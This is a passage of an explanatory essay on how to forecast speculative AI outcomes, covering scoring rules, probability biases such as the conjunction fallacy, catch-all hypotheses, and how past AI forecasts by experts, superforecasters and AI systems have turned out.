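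A short proof shows that the cost always has a limit. The probability a forecaster gives to a whole record of outcomes is the product of their successive forecasts, so their total log loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the forecaster gave a hypothesis H a prior of w, then w times H's probability for the record is part of the forecaster's own probability for it. The other hypotheses can only add to this, so

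forecaster's probability for the record ≥ w × H's probability for the record

and taking negative logarithms gives

forecaster's total loss ≤ H's total loss + ln(1 ÷ w)

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out this derivation. If w is 0.05, the forecaster loses at most ln 20 (3.0) points more than someone who trusted H from the start. The other hypotheses share the remaining 95%, so by the same reasoning, including H when it is false adds at most ln(1 ÷ 0.95) (0.05) points to the loss. Both limits apply to the total across all forecasts, however many there are.

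The loss from leaving out a true hypothesis has no such limit. If jumps really happen in 80% of quarters, a forecaster who uses only the ordinary hypothesis falls behind by another 0.83 points each quarter on average, or 83 points over a hundred quarters.

A forecaster can consider many hypotheses without adding much loss. For a finite set of hypotheses, *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) gives the limit on the added loss as the logarithm of their number. With equal priors on a thousand hypotheses, the forecaster's total loss is at most 6.9 points above that of the best one, and with a million it is at most 13.8.

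The proof assumes that each hypothesis assigns a probability to every outcome, but not that any of the hypotheses is true. "AI will change everything" assigns no probabilities to next quarter's outcomes, so the forecaster cannot include it until somebody makes it specific enough to do so.

The forecaster also has to keep updating. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) compares the Bayesian method with one that uses the same weights for every forecast. With fixed weights, the guaranteed limit on how far the forecaster can fall behind grows with the number of forecasts. Someone who always gave the speculative hypothesis a weight of 5% would forecast a 23% chance of a jump every quarter. If jumps happened 80% of the time, they would be 73 points behind the speculative hypothesis after a hundred quarters.

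According to *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014), a fixed limit is possible only for scoring rules called mixable. Log loss and the Brier score are mixable, but the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not. To get the limit with the Brier score, the forecaster has to reweight the hypotheses by their Brier scores instead of by Bayes' rule. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) adds that the limit covers the predictions but not averages calculated from the same credences, such as an average estimate of how fast AI is improving.

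For the Singularity, the most important assumption is that the hypotheses make repeated predictions that people can check. A loss of three points spread over a hundred forecasts is 0.03 per forecast. On a single forecast, three points is the loss from giving 5% to what happened, far worse than the 0.69 from saying 50%. The bound is therefore a good reason to include a hypothesis about how fast time horizons will grow, but a much weaker reason to include one about whether self-improving machines would level off.

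### Good's theorem on free information

Two years after describing the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good proved that a rational person should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of this result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that will succeed only in fine weather.

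Suppose the trip is worth 100 units if the weather is fine and −60 if it rains, and each has a 50% chance. Going has an expected value of 20 and staying at home is worth 0, so the photographer should go. Now suppose a free weather forecast is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. If it predicts fine weather, the trip's expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. If it predicts rain, the value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, and the photographer should stay at home. The two predictions are equally likely, so checking the forecast raises the expected value from 20 to 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 0 = 34.

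Good's proof generalises this. Let f(j, k) be the expected value of choosing option j when the evidence turns out to be k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected value of looking at the evidence first and then choosing the best option for each result. The right side is the expected value of choosing one option in advance. The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who looks at the evidence can still choose that same option every time. The two sides are equal only if one option would be best whatever the evidence showed.

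The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that free evidence also improves expected accuracy under any strictly proper scoring rule whenever it might change a credence, even if it could not change a decision. Before checking the weather forecast, the photographer has a credence of 50% and an expected Brier score of 0.25. Afterwards, the credence is either 80% or 20%, and the expected score is 0.16.

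The theorem supports looking at evidence about a speculative hypothesis, but it has exceptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem can fail in games, where a person's choice affects how likely the other possibilities are. For instance, a government that inspects a rival's AI laboratory may alarm the rival into working faster. People who give extra weight to bad outcomes may also reasonably decline free information, because they do not maximize expected value.

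Thinking about a hypothesis takes time. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo imagines a beginner who wonders whether they should consider as many hypotheses about evil demons and simulated worlds as they can, to be more like an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian has unlimited computing power and can include every possible universe, but a person who tried would have no time left for the likely ones.

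Good's theorem also assumes that people respond to the evidence correctly. If the photographer became 95% sure of rain after hearing a joke about umbrellas, the joke would make the decision worse. The main practical objection to considering speculative hypotheses is that people respond badly to them.

### How small probabilities add up

Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 unusual claims and gives each a 5% chance, but only one comes true. Giving each claim the correct 0.1% would have produced an average Brier score of 0.001. The inflated forecasts add (0.05 − 0.001)² = 0.0024 to that, making the score more than three times as bad. Over all 1,000 claims, the extra error is 2.4 points, which is more than the forecaster would get from being certain and wrong about two claims.

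Log loss rises by about 0.046 per claim, or 46 points altogether. This is consistent with the limit, since each false hypothesis can add at most 0.05 and the forecaster has included 999 of them.

Assigning too low a probability can increase error more. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to events that happen 5% of the time, the Brier score again rises by 0.0024 per forecast, but log loss rises by 0.148, about three times as much as in the first case. A forecaster who cares mainly about not ruling out the truth has some reason to give speculative hypotheses higher probabilities, though not to give every strange idea the same 5%.

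A forecaster who gives 5% to each of twenty mutually exclusive hypotheses about a transformed world has assigned all 100% and left nothing for an ordinary future in which none of them happens. If that future arrives, the forecaster's log loss is infinite. The forecaster can avoid this by first deciding how much probability the hypotheses deserve together, say 20%, and then dividing it among them, which gives an average of 1% each.

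Careful attempts to express ignorance can inflate small probabilities too. In *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation whose makers will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea. Pressed for numbers, he spreads his credence evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude. He puts 1% on the chance being between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, and so on up to 1% on its being between 10% and 100%. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the journalist correctly calculates the mean and reports a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

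Nine-tenths of that figure comes from the top range, to which the cosmologist gave 1% only because he gave every range 1%. The result also depends heavily on where he stopped. The mean would have been 1 in 23 if he had stopped at 10⁻¹⁰, and 1 in 2,300 if he had stopped at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. One reader of the essay replied that the calculation was sound but the prior was wrong, which seems right. Saying "I don't know" did not justify giving 1% to a world in which shutdown is a serious danger.

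He could have checked his estimate by asking whether he would give the same answer about each of 300 mutually exclusive catastrophes. If so, his probabilities would add up to about 130%, when they cannot exceed 100%. The same reader pointed out that errors in small probabilities tend to be upward, because a probability cannot go below zero. If the true chance is 0.1%, an estimate can easily be several percentage points too high but cannot be more than 0.1 points too low.

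### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it requires the suspension and an invasion as well. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

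People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one study, forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but gave 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The price rise supplied a cause for the fall, which made the combination easier to believe.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps reading about Poland reminded one group of a real danger that the other had failed to consider, in which case 0.47% might have been closer to the truth. The results show that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which was more accurate.

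This defence is weaker for other experiments. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Although the students could see both statements, 58% chose the second. In another version, students estimated the percentage of men in each group, and 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The share who did so fell to 25% when students were asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, and to 11% when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

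The conjunction fallacy has replicated fairly well. Its best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman whom many people judge more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. A preregistered replication with 1,032 people found the effect again. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that paying people for correct answers improved their judgments only slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations.

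*Burdensome Details* applies the result to futurists, who could make a history of the future more convincing by adding details. The error is fairly easy to correct when readers see the short and long versions side by side. But a reader of *AI 2027* sees only the long version, and has to remember that each added event makes the whole story less likely.

### What a list leaves out

People also judge an event more likely when somebody lists the ways it could happen. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis is its share of the total support:

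judged probability = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

Suppose "transformative AI before 2040" and "no transformative AI before 2040" each have 3 units of support in someone's mind, so each gets 50%. A talk about several routes to transformative AI might raise support for the first hypothesis to 5 units, and its judged probability to 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%. An equally detailed talk about possible delays could bring it back to 50%. If the person already knew about all the routes and delays, neither talk gives them a reason to change their forecast.

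Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea by telling 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The second group gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, because they had been reminded of what "none of the above" included. They gave gastroenteritis 16% on average, compared with 31% in the first group.

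In another test, 52 doctors read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the chance of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

These four outcomes cover every possibility, but the averages add up to 164%. Compared with published figures, every group had overestimated the outcome it was asked about. When medical students judged only whether a patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The overestimation therefore came from leaving several alternatives unnamed. A forecaster who asks experts separately about the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s should expect the same overestimation, and could reduce it by asking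 each expert to divide 100% among all the periods.

Longer lists can lower estimates. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked students about a girl who loves her stuffed animals. Some judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, while others judged how likely she was to hate "horses or some other types of pets". Across several such questions, naming an atypical example lowered the average estimate from 56.2% to 44.6%. Naming a typical one, such as tarantulas here, made no clear difference.

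The effect was reliable across participants but less so across questions, since only seven remained in the analysis. Still, it suggests that mentioning a far-fetched example can make a reasonable hypothesis seem less likely. Someone who hears about "superhuman AI, whether from uploaded brains or in some other way" may give it a lower probability than someone who hears only about "superhuman AI".

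Forecasts also depend on how people divide the possibilities. Someone with little knowledge may start by giving each option an equal share, then adjust too little. They would start near 50% if the question is whether the Singularity will come in the 2030s or not, but near 10% if the 2030s are one of ten periods. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several classic experiments with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the effect. FORRT's replication database entry, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, records the outcome as mixed, with weaker effects than in the original.

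### When imagining alternatives helps

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports both benefits and dangers. Tetlock divided political experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes made better forecasts and were more willing to change their minds. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the correct change was from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%.

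Few experts of either kind spontaneously asked what would happen if their worldview was wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in a theory that gives an event a 90% chance, and would give the event a 30% chance if the theory were false. The forecast should be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. A forecaster who considers only the theory would say 90%, so considering the alternative removes an error of 12 percentage points.

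But foxes could also be too open-minded. When Tetlock had experts work through scenarios of how events might turn out, they judged more of the scenarios plausible, and the open-minded experts were especially likely to do so. CXO Advisory's summary of the book for investors describes the danger as confusion in which the probabilities of the alternatives add up to more than 100%. This happens when experts give probability to new possibilities without taking enough away from the ones they already had.

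Thinking of reasons against one's own opinion helps most. In 1980 the psychologists Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People's confidence became more realistic when they wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a reason in its favour. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors break "some other diagnosis" into specific illnesses before deciding how confident to be in the main diagnosis.

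This suggests that the same speculative scenario can improve one person's forecast and worsen another's. A sceptic who had never considered how AI might speed up AI research could learn from a scenario in which it does. A reader who already finds that scenario convincing would probably gain more by imagining how a shortage of computing power, a law or a technical obstacle might prevent it.

Scenarios are also safer when people check their numbers afterwards. Collins's *Better forecasting* reports that the Good Judgment Project gave some of its forecasters less than an hour of training a year in developing scenarios. The training covered best and worst cases and the main causes of change, and also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Collins calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement.

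### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A complete distribution needs a *catch-all hypothesis*, the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is true. An ideal Bayesian wouldn't need one, because their list would already contain every possible universe. Other forecasters have to decide how much probability to give the catch-all.

A forecaster can estimate how much probability to reserve for unlisted outcomes from how often earlier lists have failed. If something unlisted happened in 6 of 40 earlier cases, Laplace's rule gives (6 + 1) ÷ (40 + 2), or about 17%, for the next list. This is only a starting point, since the earlier lists probably dealt with more familiar subjects than superhuman AI. The study of doctors suggests another check, which is to name three more possibilities. If the forecaster then wants to give these and the remaining unlisted outcomes much more probability in total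 than the original reserve, that reserve was too small.

The catch-all is awkward to update because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, and nobody knows what an unknown hypothesis would predict. Suppose a forecaster has two hypotheses and then sees evidence that neither led them to expect. The result depends on a guess:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance it gave the evidence | Posterior if the catch-all's chance is 6% | Posterior if it is 24% |
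|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 33% | 17% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Catch-all | 10% | a guess | 33% | 67% |

The guess changes the final number considerably, but in both cases the catch-all gains at least 23 percentage points. The forecaster should look for a new hypothesis, as Lifland and colleagues did when METR's findings were so improbable under their model.

Suppose someone proposes hypothesis C, which would have given the evidence a 48% chance. The forecaster should go back to the catch-all's original 10%, decide how much of it C would have deserved before the evidence arrived, and then apply Bayes' rule. Taking C's share from the catch-all's new probability would count the evidence twice, because the evidence has already raised that probability. If C would have deserved 2%, and the remaining catch-all gives the evidence a 6% chance, C ends up at 36%. A and B fall to 23%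 each and the catch-all to 18%.

A forecaster can easily set the 2% too high because C's inventor already knew the evidence. If the inventor could have made up a similar hypothesis for each of 100 different results, those hypotheses would have to share the original 10%, leaving 0.1% each. C would then end up at about 3%, despite explaining the evidence so well. A new hypothesis deserves a higher probability when it also makes a prediction that its inventor has not yet been able to check.

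Taking C's probability from the catch-all leaves A twice as likely as B before the evidence. That is reasonable if C is just a third possibility, but some new ideas change how likely the old ones seem. For example, someone who had considered only one way of building human-level AI should become more confident that people will build it after hearing of a second way that might work if the first failed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes philosophers' work on this problem, including Richard Bradley's distinction between adding a new possibility and dividing an existing one more finely.

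It also describes a principle from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, under which people's present credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have after thinking of new possibilities. The principle takes the rule that nobody should expect their own credence to rise and applies it to new ideas. If a forecaster has found on project after project that newly noticed obstacles push the finishing date back, they should allow for unknown obstacles now. They don't need to know what the obstacles are, but they need some reason to think that surprises will mostly shift the date in one direction.

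### Confidence of one in a million

Scott Alexander criticised the opposite mistake after an organisation published a calculator for estimating the risk from AI. The lowest probability users could choose for dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%, and some complained that they wanted to enter one in a million or less. One of them gave those odds even for human-level AI.

Alexander replied that a calibrated forecaster who makes a million predictions at that level of confidence should expect only one to be wrong. At 25 predictions a page, the predictions would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. He doubted that anyone could make that many predictions about the technology of the next century, such as "There will be no superintelligent AI", with only one mistake. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew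 two years later.

He also cited experiments in which people who claimed one-in-a-million confidence in their answers to true-or-false questions were wrong about 5% of the time. A survey of readers of the website LessWrong asked about a topic closer to the Singularity, whether there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy. About 80 people were at least 99.9% sure that there are, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that there are not. Whichever group is right, at least about 80 of these 250 people are wrong.

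The argument's arithmetic is sound, because the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the probabilities of being wrong, even if the predictions are not independent. But the argument applies only to predictions that are all equally likely to be right, and a million of those can be easy to write. In a lottery with 100 million tickets, one could predict, by name, that each of a million ticket holders will lose, and most likely every prediction would be right.

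Alexander himself says that the lottery forecaster has a model that justifies the number, because everyone knows how many tickets there are and that each has the same chance. A long record can also justify such confidence. If 5,000 well-known theorems have each stood for 200 years without being refuted, that makes a million theorem-years without a failure. Under this argument, one-in-a-million confidence about superintelligence could be right, but it needs a model or a record to support it, and the people who complained about the calculator had neither.

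A forecaster who uses a model must also allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of superintelligence this century at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and a 1% chance of superintelligence in that case, the total chance is about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the possible error. Alexander recalls a group of investment bankers whose trading strategy missed its targets in the financial crisis, the year after their model had put the chance of a miss in a given year at 1 in 10¹³⁵.

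His best argument estimates the probability of individual routes to human-level AI, which does not require a million predictions. If there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far more intelligent than any who have lived, and a 1% chance that they would then build human-level AI, this route alone contributes 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the sceptic's total of one in a million. He also suggests that most of the difficulty of building a human-level mind may lie in reaching the level of a rat. If there is a 10% chance of this and a 10% chance that researchers will reach that level this century, the contribution is 1 in 100. The sceptic can dispute these figures, but can keep the total at one in a million only by putting every such route below that.

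The same reasoning allows very low probabilities for detailed stories. If a story has twenty independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is less than one in a million. A forecaster can reasonably give odds that low to one exact account of how superhuman AI will arrive, while giving a far higher probability to its arriving at all.

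## How forecasts of advanced AI have turned out

Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. If he meant 55%, his Brier score was 0.30 when the century ended without one. He would have scored 1 if he had been certain of the machine, so giving a probability spared him most of the penalty. A sceptic who was certain that nobody would build it would have scored a perfect 0. On more recent questions, most of them narrower, the people who expected more from AI have forecast better.

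### Ninety-five predicted dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when machines would match human thinking. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

- If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
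- If it gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If it collected the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If it gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged.

Reducing each range to its midpoint puts all the predictions on one chart, but it discards how sure each person was. Someone who expected human-level AI between 2030 and 2032 and someone who expected it between 2000 and 2062 would both get 2031. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, so he would look wrong from 2018, more than a decade before his range ended. A survey of many researchers also counts as one prediction, the same as a single journalist's guess.

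Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Even so, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important, but nobody can prove the researcher wrong until late in their career. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 had about the same time spans as the rest.

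If every generation predicts advanced AI in "twenty years", most generations will be wrong, but we can't tell from the pattern which ones. Someone who said 16 to 25 years in 2012 meant 2028 to 2037, which includes Alexander's current median of 2034. The clustering of forecasts around twenty years is a reason to distrust how people arrived at their dates, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular date is wrong.

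Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the more cynical theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the predicted date fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them (22%).

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and both authors agreed with her. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding about what the coding meant led to the false conclusion. Grace could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

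The study therefore does not show whether expertise helps. The clustering across all 95 predictions should still hold after the correction, since it does not depend on who counts as an expert. In any case, the comparison could not show which group was more accurate, because it measured how far ahead the predicted dates were, and most of those dates had not yet arrived.

Armstrong and Sotala also doubted the experts because research on expert judgement suggests that people do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and somebody who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for feedback. They recommended breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* summarises a later study of five famous predictions, which found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert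 judgement.

### Milestones in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts debated human extinction also asked for interim predictions. Its organisers, a research group called the Forecasting Research Institute, put 172 questions to 169 people, and 38 of the questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four results in AI that then happened:

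| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If we treat each group's figure as a single forecast, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25 on these questions but done badly on the rest of the tournament, where many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

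The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad received a Brier score of 0.95, barely better than the 1 that a forecast of 0% would have received. Log loss separates the two more clearly, at 3.8 for 2.3% and infinity for 0%.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were wrong:

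| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected rapid technical change, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The tournament's results are therefore not a reason to raise the probability of every ambitious forecast about technology.

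Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of each long-term risk was close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy to judge whose views on those risks deserved more trust, as they had hoped to do. The scores therefore give a government almost no help in choosing between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the experts' 3%.

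### Who was too slow, and by how much

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared many people's forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

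Todd had himself argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to review. But he includes his own misses, some of them large:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
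| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date, although formal validation of the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people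 to predict such progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters' underestimates mainly concern what AI can do and what customers will pay for it. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

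Todd attributes his errors partly to a change in the trend. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. Suppose a forecaster thinks a measure is equally likely to grow threefold or tenfold a year. After two years it will have grown 9-fold or 100-fold, so a halfway forecast of 30-fold will be wrong by a factor of about three in either case. A distribution with one peak near 9 and another near 100 would show that the halfway figure is among the less likely results.

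He also misjudged how scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another gain of two percentage points when the score is at 10% will forecast 12%, which is eight points too low. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### Distributions against flat predictions

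None of these studies compares forecasters who gave distributions with those who made flat predictions on the same questions. The recent results suggest that what forecasters expected mattered more than which of the two forms they used. Superforecasters are practised at spreading probability over outcomes, yet company leaders who made flat predictions were closer to the truth. The leaders could see unreleased models and had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, so their success doesn't show that flat predictions are a better method.

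Distributions let a forecaster measure how surprised to be by an outcome. Todd checked five outcomes against his formal forecasts. Three fell within his stated intervals, and two were far above them. If each interval had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time. Two misses are therefore unremarkable, but both were in the same direction, which gave Todd a reason to look for a common cause.

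*AI 2027* is a rare case in which a story can be compared with the distribution behind it. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the story, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. But the story was too slow on revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

"AI 2027" appeared in April 2025 and describes AI far surpassing the best humans by the end of 2027, about 33 months later. If progress ran at 70–90% of that speed, AI would reach the same point between about May 2028 and March 2029. Readers who took the year in the title as a flat prediction would then think the forecast was wrong, but those who knew that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 would think he had done rather well.

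But this calculation assumes a constant pace, while in the story much of the later progress comes from AI speeding up its own development. The story's most important claims and the authors' distributions over dates have yet to be tested. Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so his record depends on which version one scores. On narrower questions, the group has also sometimes forecast too slow a pace, as it did for the speed-up that METR's findings implied in November.

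### When AI makes the forecasts

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people do. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up on the institute's own test. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

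This too happened sooner than many people expected. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver estimated that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen estimated one or two. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus users put the chance of an AI winning that summer's cup at 15%.

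A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Only two of the ten best humans in the spring cup were also in the top ten partway through the summer one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares today's AI with forecasts people made in 2024, and has to estimate how those people would do now.

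Comparing AI systems with people who forecast at the same time avoids that problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so the AI systems are better described as about equal to the professionals than as superhuman.

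Forecasts about the Singularity involve unusual questions, and Astral Codex Ten describes several kinds of question on which nobody knows how good AI forecasters are. One kind is *conditional* questions, about how likely one thing is if another happens. Nielsen's second and third steps are examples. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

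A *causal* question is harder still. Suppose a slowdown in AI development is most likely after a serious accident. A later catastrophe might then be more likely in futures with a slowdown than in futures without one, even though the slowdown itself reduces the danger. A government needs to know what the slowdown would cause, so relying on the conditional probability could lead it to the wrong policy. Researchers at the institute are studying the problem with a computer strategy game, because they can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

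There is also little evidence about how well AI systems make long-range forecasts, and their forecasts of AI progress have been poor. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not fix its forecasts. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that it then gives higher numbers on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

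The poor forecasts of AI progress have two possible explanations. Forecasters may have had one piece of bad luck that affected every question, in which case their usual methods should work again later. Or those methods may suit AI badly. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, but people who relied on one big idea, that more computing power reliably produces more capable models, have done better on AI. Tetlock found that foxes, who draw on many ideas, forecast politics better than hedgehogs, who rely on one, but hedgehogs may do better on AI in the 2020s. A few years of results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

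### Asking AI about catastrophe

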